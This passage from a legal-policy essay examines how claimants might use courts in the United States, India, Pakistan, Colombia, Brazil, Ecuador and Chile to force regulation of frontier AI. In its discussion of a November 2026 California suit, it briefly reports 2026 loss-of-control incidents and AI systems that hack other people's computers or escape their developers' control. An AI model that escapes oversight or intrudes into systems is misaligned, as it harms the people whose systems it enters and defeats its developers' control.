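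That takes time, and people who expect dangerous models within a few years may not have enough of it. Grande-Synthe asked the government for action in November 2018, and the case ended almost seven years later. To get results sooner, a claimant could ask for a short first deadline and a fixed date when the government must return to court.

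## The United States

Most frontier developers are American, so a court in the United States could reach companies that a Dutch or German court cannot. But the US government is probably the hardest to sue for failing to regulate these companies. The federal Constitution places no general duty on the government to act, and federal judges dismiss many claims before considering how serious the danger is.

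A claimant cannot rely on a human rights treaty the way Urgenda did, either. When the United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it declared that people could not enforce those rights directly in American courts.

### No right to protection from other people

Joshua DeShaney was four years old when his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. Social workers in Winnebago County, Wisconsin, had known of the suspected abuse for about two years. They had once taken Joshua into temporary custody and then returned him to his father.

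In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held six to three that the county had not violated Joshua DeShaney's constitutional rights. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to deprive anyone of life or liberty without due process of law. The court interpreted this as a limit on the state's own actions, and Joshua had been injured by his father.

*Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005) is even less encouraging for someone suing over AI regulation, because it shows that a law that seems to command protection may not give anyone a constitutional right to it. A Colorado court had ordered Jessica Gonzales's husband to stay away from her and their three daughters. He took the girls, the police did nothing although she contacted them repeatedly through the night, and he killed all three. A state statute told officers to use every reasonable means to enforce such orders, but the Supreme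 Court held that the police kept their discretion and that Gonzales had no constitutional entitlement to enforcement. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights found in 2011 that the United States had violated her rights, but American courts do not have to follow the commission.

The rule has exceptions. The state must protect people it holds in custody, and many lower federal courts also allow claims when an official's own act exposes someone to a danger they would not otherwise have faced. An AI claimant might try to use the second exception against President Trump's January 2025 decision to revoke an order by President Biden that required developers to report their safety tests to the government. DeShaney suggests that the claim would fail. The Supreme Court said that the county, by returning Joshua, had left him no worse off than if it had never helped him. Revoking the order likewise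 returned the public to where it had been before the order.

### Standing to prevent the end of the world

A claimant in federal court must also have standing. *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) requires a concrete injury that is actual or imminent, that the defendant caused, and that a court order would probably redress. In 2013 the Supreme Court added that a future injury must be "certainly impending", although it has sometimes accepted a substantial risk of injury instead.

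*Sancho v. Department of Energy* tested these rules in 2008. A retired American radiation safety officer and a Spanish science writer asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider because, like the complainant in the German collider case, they feared it might create black holes. They sued CERN, but focused on the American bodies that had helped to pay for the collider and supply its magnets. They mainly argued that these bodies had ignored the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires a study before any "major federal action" that significantly affects the environment.

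The judge found no such action and dismissed the case, as Cuniberti recounts in *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World* (2008). She did not need to decide whether the plaintiffs had standing, though she noted that their injury was arguably "conjectural and hypothetical". In 2010 an appeal court held that they lacked standing, because a speculative fear is not an injury and because the US government did not control the collider.

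An AI claimant would have a stronger argument on control, since the most important companies operate in the United States. She could also show a more credible threat, at least from cyberattacks. But the American courts never reached the question of how likely a catastrophe must be before the state has to act, which the German judges did address.

### What Juliana and Lighthiser decided

*Juliana v. United States* shows that even claimants with a proven injury can fail. In August 2015, 21 young people sued the federal government in Oregon. They argued that, beyond failing to act, it had promoted fossil fuels for decades through leases, permits and subsidies while knowing that the fuels would damage the climate. In 2016 the trial judge, Ann Aiken, recognised a constitutional right to a climate system capable of sustaining human life.

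In January 2020 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, ordered the case dismissed by two votes to one. The majority accepted that some plaintiffs had suffered concrete injuries and that federal policy might have contributed to them, but held that the courts could not provide redress. The plaintiffs wanted an order that the government prepare and carry out a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions. The majority thought judges would have to supervise such a plan for decades and make policy choices that belong to Congress and the president. It also thought a declaration alone was unlikely to reduce the plaintiffs' injuries.

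The dissenting judge, Josephine Staton, compared the government to one that sees an asteroid heading for Earth and shuts down its only defences. She thought courts could at least order the government to stop making things worse.

The plaintiffs then narrowed their claim to a request for a declaration, and Judge Aiken let them continue. In May 2024 the Ninth Circuit ordered her to dismiss the case, and on 24 March 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear it, ending Juliana after nearly ten years without a trial.

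Two months later, 22 young people tried a narrower approach in Montana. In *Lighthiser v. Trump* they challenged three of the president's executive orders, which promoted fossil fuels, declared an energy emergency and supported coal. Judge Dana Christensen heard their witnesses for two days in September 2025. He found overwhelming evidence that climate change harmed the plaintiffs and that the orders would make it worse. But he dismissed the case on 15 October because he considered himself bound by *Juliana*. Enforcing an injunction would have required him to examine a vast number of federal agency decisions. The plaintiffs appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

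An order on frontier AI would be easier to supervise than one on energy because it would concern a few companies instead of the whole economy, and a claimant could use this difference to distinguish Juliana. But the climate plaintiffs could point to the government's own actions. A claimant who complains only that the government has not regulated private developers would face DeShaney as well as Juliana.

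### Petitioning an agency

American environmental groups have won more by enforcing statutes than by invoking the Constitution. The Administrative Procedure Act lets anyone petition a federal agency to make a rule. If the agency refuses, a court can review its reasons. If the agency does not answer, a court can compel action that it has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed".

The most famous example is *Massachusetts v. EPA*. Campaigners petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency in 1999 to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The EPA refused in 2003, partly because it thought regulation unwise. In 2007 the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that policy preferences were not enough to justify the refusal. The Clean Air Act says that the agency "shall" regulate pollutants from cars if it judges that they endanger public health or welfare, so the agency had to answer that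 question. It found in 2009 that greenhouse gases endanger people, and revoked that finding in February 2026.

Courts sometimes set deadlines too. In 2009 the EPA agreed to a petition for stricter limits on lead in paint and dust, then did almost nothing for eight years. The Ninth Circuit gave it 90 days to propose a rule.

This route requires a statute that commands something specific. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups sued to make a federal agency keep off-road vehicles out of possible wilderness areas, which it had a statutory duty to preserve. The Supreme Court unanimously refused to order this, because a judge can compel only a discrete action that the law requires, and this duty left the agency to decide how to fulfil it. A statute telling an agency to "keep AI safe" would have the same defect.

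No federal statute orders an agency to test or license frontier models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It has confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). But the FTC chooses its own cases. If it used its general powers to create a licensing system, the companies could cite *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which requires clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance. A claimant could therefore win an order to regulate, and another court could then strike down the regulation.

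Congress could remove this obstacle. Swenson reports that Democrats, who won back control of Congress in November 2026, stress the need to regulate AI. Campaigners who want to be able to sue later should ask that any bill name an agency, set a deadline and let citizens sue if the agency misses it. The Clean Air Act already allows citizen suits of this kind.

### What Washington did in 2026

Even if US law recognised a duty to protect, the US government could now point to at least as much action as a European government could. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model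 Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

These measures largely defeat a claim of total inaction. A claimant would have to argue instead that they are inadequate, and she would have a reasonable case on the facts. The framework is voluntary, and the administration can withdraw a model, or decline to, without a published standard. By early November the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

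In Canada and Britain, claimants have something to challenge once the government acts, but this approach works poorly in the United States. The Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the president's own orders, and Congress has exempted most export control decisions from review under it. Developers have the best chance of challenging a withdrawal, but they would want less control. A member of the public could more realistically sue under the Freedom of Information Act for the government's test results and procedures. The exemptions for national security and trade secrets could block her request, but she would not need to show that AI endangers her.

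### State constitutions

Each state has its own constitution, and state courts do not have to follow the federal rules on standing. Some state constitutions also impose positive obligations. Washington's makes education the state's "paramount duty". The Washington Supreme Court held in 2012 that the state was underfunding its schools, and from 2015 it fined the state $100,000 a day until the legislature provided the money. At least some American judges are therefore willing to enforce a duty to act if the text is clear enough.

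Climate cases rely on constitutional clauses that protect the environment, such as Montana's guarantee of a "clean and healthful environment". In *Held v. Montana*, 16 young people challenged a law that stopped state agencies from considering greenhouse gases when they reviewed projects such as coal mines. They won at trial in 2023, and the Montana Supreme Court upheld the judgment by six votes to one on 18 December 2024. The court refused to excuse the state on the ground that Montana's emissions make little difference to the world.

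Held is the nearest American counterpart to Urgenda on that last point, but its remedy was much easier. The court struck down a ban on considering greenhouse gas emissions in environmental reviews, but did not order Montana to cut emissions. An AI claimant could bring a similar case if a state forbade its officials to consider AI risks, but that is not the usual complaint.

Hawaii went further when it settled *Navahine v. Hawaii Department of Transportation* in June 2024, days before the trial. Thirteen young people had sued the department, relying on the right to a clean and healthful environment and the state's duty to conserve natural resources for the public. The state promised to eliminate greenhouse gas emissions from ground transport and from sea and air travel between the islands by 2045, and the court can supervise the agreement until then. However, a settlement sets no precedent.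 Hawaii's leaders were also willing to make the promise, and state law already contained climate targets.

Cases in Pennsylvania and New York are closer to a lawsuit over frontier AI, because people there sued to make the state regulate private polluters.

- Pennsylvania's constitution has protected clean air and pure water since 1971. In *Funk v. Wolf* (2016), young people asked a court to order state agencies to study and regulate greenhouse gases. The court accepted that they had standing, but dismissed the case because the clause did not oblige the agencies to take those particular steps.
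- New Yorkers voted in 2021 to add a right to clean air and water and a healthful environment. Neighbours of a foul-smelling private landfill near Rochester used it to sue the state for not stopping the nuisance. In July 2024 an appeal court dismissed their claim against the state, holding that judges could not compel it to take enforcement action against a private company.

Both courts recognised a constitutional right but would not order the government to regulate third parties on that basis. The Montana plaintiffs avoided this problem because they were challenging a law the state itself had passed.

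### Could any state clause reach AI?

The environmental clauses could apply to a data centre whose gas turbines pollute the air. Applying them to a model's capabilities would require a much broader reading of the text. A pathogen made with a model's help might make the environment less healthful, but if that were enough for a court to regulate software, "environment" would cover nearly every threat to health.

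State public health clauses fit AI risks better. Michigan's constitution says that the legislature "shall pass suitable laws for the protection and promotion of the public health", and New York's and Hawaii's also make the state responsible for protecting health. An AI-aided pandemic or an attack on hospitals plainly concerns public health, and Michigan's text comes close to the duty to legislate that other American constitutions lack. But a court would probably let the legislature decide which laws are "suitable". A claimant might obtain a declaration if Michigan had no relevant law, but it already has laws on hospitals, epidemics and computer crime.

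A narrow statute may again be more useful than a broad constitutional clause. In September 2025 California passed a law that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of those reports. If it failed to, a resident could ask a California court to order publication. The duty is specific enough for a judge to enforce, though enforcing it would not by itself make any model safer.

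Federal politics threatens even these routes. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told officials to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws they considered onerous. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, but a court can strike one down if it conflicts with a federal statute or burdens trade between the states too heavily. Congress can also pre-empt state laws by passing a federal statute that displaces them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation, but the idea has returned in several forms since.

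Pre-emption would work much like harmonisation in the EU. Federal law overrides state constitutions as well as state statutes, so a Michigan judge could not order the legislature to pass a law that Congress had forbidden. The EU replaced national rules with common duties for developers, whereas Congress could displace state law and put very little in its place. A claimant would then have no state duty to enforce and, after DeShaney, no federal one.

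### Suing the developers

Because the government is hard to sue, American litigants have mostly sued the companies instead. Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar of philosophy and neuroscience in Hawaii, spent two years trying to persuade state legislators to create an office of AI safety. When that failed, he sued OpenAI in federal court in 2025. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he describes claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and public nuisance. He wanted a pause in Hawaii until OpenAI adopted safety measures it had endorsed, such as giving 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research.

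OpenAI replied that AI regulation is a "political question" for Congress and the president. Courts' reluctance to make policy can therefore protect a company as well as a government. OpenAI also argued that Hunt had not alleged a sufficient injury, and that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product (MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments*, 2025). Hunt answered by citing the Navahine settlement as a framework for preventing irreversible technological harm (MLex's *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied*, 2025). The comparison is weak because Navahine concerned a state department's constitutional duties, which OpenAI does not have.

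State governments have more power to sue than private citizens do. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT is. On 28 September he asked a court in Highlands County (WLRN, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026) to stop the company from developing new models without outside safeguards. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The Florida motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, seeking penalties and an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

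The pause suggests that a suit can influence a developer before any judge rules, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for it.

### The California suit of November 2026

Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed the broadest of these cases in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026. They are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The law lets a court treat a breach of another law as unfair competition, and the plaintiffs argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems.

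Bot Mutiny lists five practices that they call unlawful:

1. letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
2. developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
4. deploying systems that hack other people's computers
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The California nonprofits want a court order that would halt more capable AI systems and stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into them on their own, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

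Much of the evidence comes from the defendants. Besides the loss-of-control incidents of 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs cite a securities filing of 10 November, in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The companies will find it awkward to deny these dangers, much as the Dutch state could not dispute climate science it had already accepted.

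Suing under the Unfair Competition Law avoids some of the problems that a suit against the government would face. The plaintiffs don't have to show that the government has a duty to act, and federal standing rules do not apply in a state court. To have standing under the law, however, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, which probably explains why the nonprofits say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat. The California Supreme Court accepted diverted resources as such a loss in 2023, in a case between a doctors' association and the insurer Aetna.

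The main difficulty is whether a nuisance can consist largely of a future catastrophe. California has applied nuisance law to products before. In 2017 an appeal court upheld an order making three companies pay to remove lead paint from old houses, because they had promoted the paint while knowing that it poisoned children. In that case the hazard already existed, since the paint was on the walls. The AI plaintiffs can show actual hacking, which supports an order against practices of the fourth kind, but they need a much bigger inference to justify stopping all models that are more capable.

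The companies can also argue that California's legislature considered frontier AI in 2025 and chose a transparency law over a ban. Under the state's case law, a business practice is safe from an unfair competition claim if a statute clearly permits it, but not merely because no statute forbids it. The 2025 law regulates frontier development without expressly authorising it, so this defence may well fail. The judge could still decline to act because such a large question of economic policy belongs to the legislature. A federal statute that pre-empted state AI law might also end the case, depending on its wording.

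If the plaintiffs overcame all this, the judge would need to define "more capable". There is no agreed measure of capability, so the order could face the same problem as a claim against a state. An order to prevent AI agents from entering other people's systems without permission would be much easier to write and enforce, and plaintiffs are more likely to win one.

The developers also face pressure not to slow down. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* describes a suit claiming that they broke antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown. A court-ordered limit would avoid that risk, because a company that stops on a judge's order has not made an agreement with its rivals.

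Meta declined to comment on the San Francisco suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. By 13 November no defendant had filed an answer and no judge had ruled.

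## Public interest litigation in South Asia and Latin America

Courts in South Asia and much of Latin America hear public interest litigation, meaning cases that people bring on behalf of the public, or of others who cannot easily sue, rather than over an injury of their own. A claimant there would usually get past the question of standing, on which an American federal court can dismiss a case before considering how serious the danger is. Indians have already asked their courts several times to make the government regulate AI, with little success so far.

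### How these courts lower the barriers

India's Supreme Court relaxed its standing rules in 1981, when it held that any member of the public acting in good faith can sue on behalf of people who cannot sue for themselves because of poverty or another disadvantage. Judges have since treated letters as petitions. Article 32 of the constitution lets a petitioner go straight to the Supreme Court to enforce a fundamental right, and Article 226 allows similar petitions in the state high courts. Most petitioners rely on the right to life in Article 21, which the Supreme Court interprets to include health, livelihood and a clean environment.

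The court can also keep a case open, issue further orders and supervise how officials carry them out, a practice called continuing mandamus. In 1995 the landowner T.N. Godavarman Thirumulpad petitioned the court over illegal logging in the Nilgiri hills. The court has used his case to supervise India's forests ever since, including after his death in 2016.

Judges occasionally write the missing law themselves. In *Vishaka* (1997) they drew up binding rules against sexual harassment at work, to apply until parliament legislated, which took sixteen years. Urgenda could not have obtained such rules from a Dutch court.

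In Colombia, anyone can file a tutela, a request for urgent protection of a fundamental right. No lawyer is necessary, and the judge must decide within ten days. Chile and Ecuador have similar actions.

Brazil has an action for unconstitutional omission, which challenges the authorities' failure to adopt a law or measure that the constitution requires. A British court could not hear such a claim against Parliament. Ordinary Brazilians cannot file the action, because the constitution reserves it for the president, state governors, parties with seats in Congress, the national bar association and a few others.

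### A letter about power lines

In January 1992 four Islamabad residents wrote a letter protesting against a grid station that WAPDA, the state utility, planned to build near their homes. They feared that electromagnetic fields from the high-voltage lines would harm their health. A supporter sent the letter to Pakistan's Supreme Court, which accepted it as a human rights case.

In *Ms. Shehla Zia and Ors. v. WAPDA* (1994), a case before the Supreme Court of Pakistan, the residents submitted magazine clippings, research articles and scientists' opinions, some of which linked power lines to childhood leukaemia. WAPDA cited a reference book and said nobody near its other stations had complained. The judges declined to decide which side was right about the science (paragraph 8). They thought the uncertainty was a reason for caution, and criticised WAPDA for sticking to a plan based on studies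 two decades old.

The court drew on the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration, which was not binding law in Pakistan but had "persuasive value" (9). It held that the right to life protects people from hazards from grid stations, factories and similar installations. It also let the residents speak for the many people who did not know they might be at risk (12).

With both sides' consent, the court appointed an engineering company to examine the plan, report within four weeks and suggest changes. It told WAPDA to announce every future grid station publicly and hear objections before finalising the plan (16). It also recommended, but did not order, a commission of unbiased scientists whose permission WAPDA would need (11). Years later, Dawn reported that the local electricity company still had to notify the court four weeks before starting work on the station.

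In Shehla Zia, the Pakistani court was more generous to claimants than any European court has been in a judgment on uncertain risk. It acted on a danger that the evidence had not ruled out. In Germany, a woman who feared that a particle collider would create black holes lost because she could not give a coherent account of the danger. The Pakistani judges also ordered remedies that an AI claimant would want, such as an outside technical review.

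However, WAPDA was a state body building the station itself, so the court did not have to make the state regulate a private company. A government could also point out that three decades of research have not established that the magnetic fields around power lines cause leukaemia, and that the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed the fields in 2002 as only possibly carcinogenic. Arguably, a four-week review and a public hearing were worth having even if the fields are harmless, but that argument would not justify an expensive order, such as a ban on new AI models.

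### The farmer and the climate commission

Pakistan adopted a climate policy in 2012 and later a framework for carrying it out, but officials did little. In 2015 a farmer, Asghar Leghari, told the Lahore High Court that this inaction threatened the country's water and food, and therefore his right to life. Justice Syed Mansoor Ali Shah agreed that September that the state's "delay and lethargy" violated fundamental rights.

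He ordered ministries to name responsible officials and list what they would do by the end of the year. Ten days later he set up a commission of officials, scientists and lawyers to advance the work. Its chairman, Parvez Hassan, had been the residents' lawyer in Shehla Zia. By January 2018 the commission reported that the authorities had completed about two thirds of the framework's priority actions. The court then dissolved it and appointed a smaller standing committee.

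This is a good result for a court order, though the figure counts completed tasks and does not measure how much better protected farmers were. Leghari also had an important advantage. He asked the court to enforce the government's own plan, so the judge never had to decide what an adequate climate policy would contain. A claimant in an AI case should therefore look for a government document with specific tasks and dates before asking for a commission.

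### A climate right without a climate law

India's main climate ruling, *Ranjitsinh*, arose from conservationists' efforts to protect the Great Indian Bustard, a bird that flies into power lines. In 2021 the Supreme Court restricted overhead lines across a huge area of Rajasthan and Gujarat. The government objected that this obstructed solar power. On 21 March 2024, the court lifted the blanket ban and left an expert committee to decide where lines should go.

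India's Supreme Court has recognised a right to be free from the adverse effects of climate change. Verfassungsblog's *India's New Constitutional Climate Right* (2024) explains that the judges derived it from the rights to life and equality. According to the passage quoted by The Quint, they acknowledged that India has no comprehensive climate statute, but did not think this meant that people lacked the right.

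An Indian court could reason the same way about AI, since it could recognise a right without a statute. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Constitutionalising Climate Action* argues that the ruling also limits the government's arbitrary use of discretion. But the court did not order India to cut emissions, and the new right helped the government, which wanted more room for solar power, rather than the petitioners. The India Forum (2024) argues that legislation built from the bottom up should now carry out the court's aims. Until such legislation exists, the right gives judges few standards for assessing what the government does.

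### What happened to India's AI petitions

Chaitanya Rohilla, a lawyer, and Rajat Sharma, a journalist, have come closer than any other petitioners to an order on AI. Both asked the Delhi High Court for action against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. In *Chaitanya Rohilla v. Union of India* (2024), the court gave the government a week to name the members of a committee and told the committee to study foreign law, including the EU's, hear victims and platforms, and report within about three months. The committee had met twice by the deadline, and the court gave it another three months, according to The Week's *Deepfakes Delhi HC grants panel 3 months for comprehensive report* (2025).

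India's Supreme Court has been less receptive. In *Narendra Kumar Goswami v. Union of India & Ors* (2025), an advocate asked it to order quarterly audits of AI platforms, a national AI regulator under a retired judge, and a court-monitored committee to draft legislation within 90 days. The judges sent him to the Delhi High Court to join the pending case.

Another advocate, Aarati Sah, asked for a licensing system for AI tools, especially those that imitate real people. The court closed her case on 4 December 2025. Meta's lawyers had told it that the government had published draft rules on AI-generated content, and the judges saw "no necessity for judicial intervention at this stage", as LiveLaw's *'Govt Already Addressing Misuse Of AI-Generated Content'* (2025) reports. The draft rules did not include the licensing system Sah wanted.

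Goswami returned in August 2026 with two more petitions. On 11 August the court referred one, on online threats and deepfakes, to the government (Prokerala's *SC asks Centre to examine representation seeking safeguards against online threats* (2026)). Two days later it did the same with the other, a broad petition on the government's own use of AI. In it, Goswami asked for an expert committee to write guidelines that would have the force of law until parliament acted, much like the Vishaka rules, and for a freeze on new high-risk state systems in the meantime (Shrivastava's *Supreme Court Declines Plea Seeking Regulation Of AI Use* (2026)).

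At the hearing, however, he pressed only for a sworn list of the high-risk AI systems that ministries use or plan to use. The judges refused even this, which gives reason to doubt that a modest request for information will succeed where a request for regulation fails.

The judges' objection that they were not experts is not very convincing, because judges are evidently willing to learn about AI when the decision is clearly theirs to make. At the same hearing, the Chief Justice said the judiciary had already regulated its own use of AI comprehensively. Two months earlier, the court had been collecting comments on draft rules for AI in courts (Supreme Court of India, *Extension of time for submission of views/comments*, 2026).

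A case in Gujarat got further. Vikas Nair asked the state's high court for a regulatory framework against deepfakes. In April 2026 the court told platforms to join Sahyog, a government portal for takedown notices, SCC Online reports. In August the platform X asked the court to modify that direction, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026). In September, at the government's request, the Supreme Court halted the case while it considered taking the matter over, according to Roy's *Supreme Court stays Gujarat HC case on AI deepfakes*.

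An Indian petitioner can thus lose whether or not the government has acted. If it has published draft rules, the court sees no need to intervene, and if it has not, the court calls the question one of policy. But in the November order on manipulation by AI, Roy reports, the judges wanted the government to consider the issue "in the first instance", so a petitioner whom the government ignores could reasonably come back. The Chief Justice, who has sat on most of these cases, retires in February 2027, and a different bench may be less reluctant to intervene.

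### Colombia: a forest, a judge and an app

On 5 April 2018 Colombia's Supreme Court decided a tutela brought by 25 children and young people against deforestation in the Amazon. The court declared the Colombian Amazon a holder of rights. It gave the government four months to prepare a plan against deforestation and five months to draw up an "intergenerational pact" with the plaintiffs, affected communities and scientists.

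The government missed the deadlines. A year after the ruling, Dejusticia, the group that had supported the plaintiffs, reported that the state had not complied and that large-scale clearing continued. Courts decide tutelas quickly, but a judge with hundreds of other urgent cases is badly placed to oversee the protection of a forest. Compliance also depended on armed groups, ranchers and dozens of local councils, whom ministers in Bogotá could not easily control.

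Colombia's Constitutional Court has had better results with narrower orders about AI. In 2023 a judge in Cartagena consulted ChatGPT while deciding whether an insurer had to pay for an autistic child's therapy, and quoted its answers in his ruling. The Constitutional Court held in August 2024 that he had not violated due process, because he had used the answers to supplement a decision he had already reasoned out. But it told judges not to let AI replace their own reasoning and ordered the body that administers the judiciary to issue guidelines, which it did in December 2024.

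In February 2025 the same court ordered disclosure of the source code of CoronApp, the state's app for tracking COVID-19. The authorities had refused a researcher's request for the code. The court held that the public's right to information covers the algorithms the state uses.

Both orders concerned the state's own use of software and named an official body that could comply by itself. They would help a claimant find out which models a ministry uses, but not obtain test results from a foreign developer unless the government already had them.

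### Brazil's missing climate money

Brazil created a fund for climate projects in 2009, but President Bolsonaro's government left it largely idle. Four political parties sued in June 2020. Rodríguez-Garavito (2025) recalls in *Climate Change on Trial* that Brazilian environmental and human rights groups had already begun to discuss a climate case at a workshop in 2016.

The parties filed an action for unconstitutional omission. The judge in charge treated it as a related type of action, for breach of a fundamental constitutional principle, and held a two-day public hearing with scientists, officials and business groups. In July 2022 the Supreme Federal Court ruled for the parties by ten votes to one. It ordered the government to operate the fund and forbade it to withhold the money.

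The court reasoned that the government has a constitutional duty to protect the climate and may not choose to do nothing. It also treated the Paris Agreement as a human rights treaty, which ranks above ordinary statutes in Brazil. Rodríguez-Garavito quotes the court's declaration that "there are no human rights on a dead or sick planet."

As in Leghari, the parties were asking the court to enforce something the state had already decided to do. Congress had created the fund, so the court could order the government to use it without designing a climate policy itself. AI has no treaty comparable to the Paris Agreement.

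### Precaution in Ecuador and Chile

Ecuador's constitution gives rights to nature and requires precaution against activities that could drive species to extinction. In November 2021 its Constitutional Court applied these provisions to Los Cedros, a protected cloud forest where a state company and its Canadian partner were exploring for metals. The judges found a risk of serious and irreversible damage, without requiring proof that exploration would wipe out any particular species. They cancelled the permits and banned mining in the forest.

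Los Cedros is a strong example of precaution with real consequences, but the court could stop the mining by revoking a permit, and frontier AI does not need one. A claimant might argue that the Ecuadorian clause's protection of species extends to humans, but the clause protects nature, and a court would probably reject such a literal reading.

The Chilean ruling on brain data is closer to what a claimant seeking AI regulation wants. Guido Girardi, a former senator, bought a headset from the American company Emotiv that records the brain's electrical activity. He complained that the company stored his data without giving him adequate control over it. Chile had amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information derived from it.

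In August 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously ordered Emotiv to delete his data. It also held that the authorities must examine new technology of this kind before anyone sells or uses it in Chile, and told the health and customs authorities to review the device. The specimen claim seeks something similar for frontier models.

Girardi's case differs from a suit over frontier AI. Chile's constitution expressly mentioned brain activity, and Girardi had an actual device and data. A headset also passes through customs, whereas people reach a frontier model over the internet. But the ruling shows that a court can require a check before sale without deciding how dangerous the product is.

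### An Indian claim from petition to order

A patients' association in Delhi that feared AI-aided attacks would shut down public hospitals could use a past attack to show what such a shutdown looks like. In late 2022, ransomware disabled the servers of AIIMS, India's leading public hospital, for about two weeks, though nobody has shown that AI played any part.

The association should write to the responsible ministries first, because the Supreme Court has repeatedly sent petitioners back to do so. If it gets no useful answer, it should file under Article 226 in the Delhi High Court, which has already given orders in an AI case. Standing will hardly be an issue.

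On the merits, the association can rely on a 1996 Supreme Court judgment about a man whom several government hospitals turned away after he fell from a train. The Court held that a state hospital violates the right to life if it fails to provide timely emergency treatment. The association would therefore be asking the state to keep its own hospitals working, which is much easier than asking it to control a developer in California. It can also cite the precautionary principle, which Indian law has recognised since a 1996 case about polluting tanneries.

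The government would answer that it published AI governance guidelines in November 2025, is setting up an AI safety institute and has a national team for cyber emergencies. Under the reasoning in Sah's case, these measures might be enough to end the petition. The association would have to show that none of them deals with hospital networks.

If the lawsuit succeeded, the court would probably appoint a committee with hospital engineers and security experts, order a report within three months and hold further hearings to check progress. It is very unlikely that the court would require developers to obtain a licence. The government could also ask the Supreme Court to take over the case, which might stop it for months, as happened in Gujarat.

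### A Brazilian claim against Congress

If Brazil still has no general AI law in force, a political party with at least one member of Congress can file an action for unconstitutional omission without showing that AI has harmed anyone. The Senate passed a bill in December 2024, but it also needs the lower house's approval.

The party must still find a constitutional provision that requires a law. Article 225 of Brazil's constitution is an unusually good candidate. It obliges the state to control the production, sale and use of techniques, methods and substances that pose a risk to life, quality of life and the environment. Congress relied partly on this clause in 2005 when it regulated genetic engineering and gave a scientific commission power to assess the risks. The party could argue that a model that can help someone make a pathogen is also a technique that poses a risk to life.

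Congress would reply that Article 225 is in the constitution's chapter on the environment, and that data protection, consumer and criminal law already cover AI. The first objection is serious, but the clause lists life separately from the environment, and a pathogen is at least a biological danger. The party should therefore lead with the risk of bioweapons, because loss of control over an AI system has a weaker connection to the environment.

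The pending bill would not necessarily defeat the action. In 2007 the court found Congress at fault for failing to pass a law on new municipalities, even though members had introduced several bills, and suggested that it pass one within eighteen months. On this point plaintiffs would be better placed than in India, where draft rules were enough to end Sah's case.

Brazil's Supreme Federal Court would most likely declare the failure to regulate frontier AI unconstitutional and set Congress a deadline. It could also impose an interim rule, as it did in 2019, when it found that Congress had failed to criminalise homophobia and applied the existing law against racism until Congress acted. An interim rule for frontier AI would be harder to write because Brazil has no similar law that the court could extend. The genetic engineering law comes closest, but its commission assesses organisms, not software.

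This claim has a better legal basis than the Indian one, but it depends more on politics because a political party must be willing to bring it. If Congress passed even a weak AI law in the meantime, the party would have to argue that the law was inadequate, and the judges would again need a standard for judging adequacy.

### Why a win may change little

Courts that are easy to petition attract many cases, and India's Supreme Court had about 90,000 pending in late 2025. Its judges can refuse an AI petition in minutes, but they may not have time for the hearings needed to supervise an order. Supervision can also take far longer than the months in which frontier models change. The Godavarman case has lasted more than thirty years.

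Indian judges also defer on economic policy. When workers challenged the sale of the state aluminium company Balco, the Supreme Court held in 2001 that courts should not judge whether the policy was wise. A government that presents AI as a source of jobs and investment would cite that case, especially against a request that the court order a licensing system.

Compliance varies with what the court orders. Colombia's judicial administrators wrote their AI guidelines within months, while the Amazon pact stalled. In India, several states responded to a 2016 ban on selling alcohol near highways by reclassifying the highways as local roads. Bookman and colleagues warn that people can become disillusioned with democracy when governments ignore court rulings.

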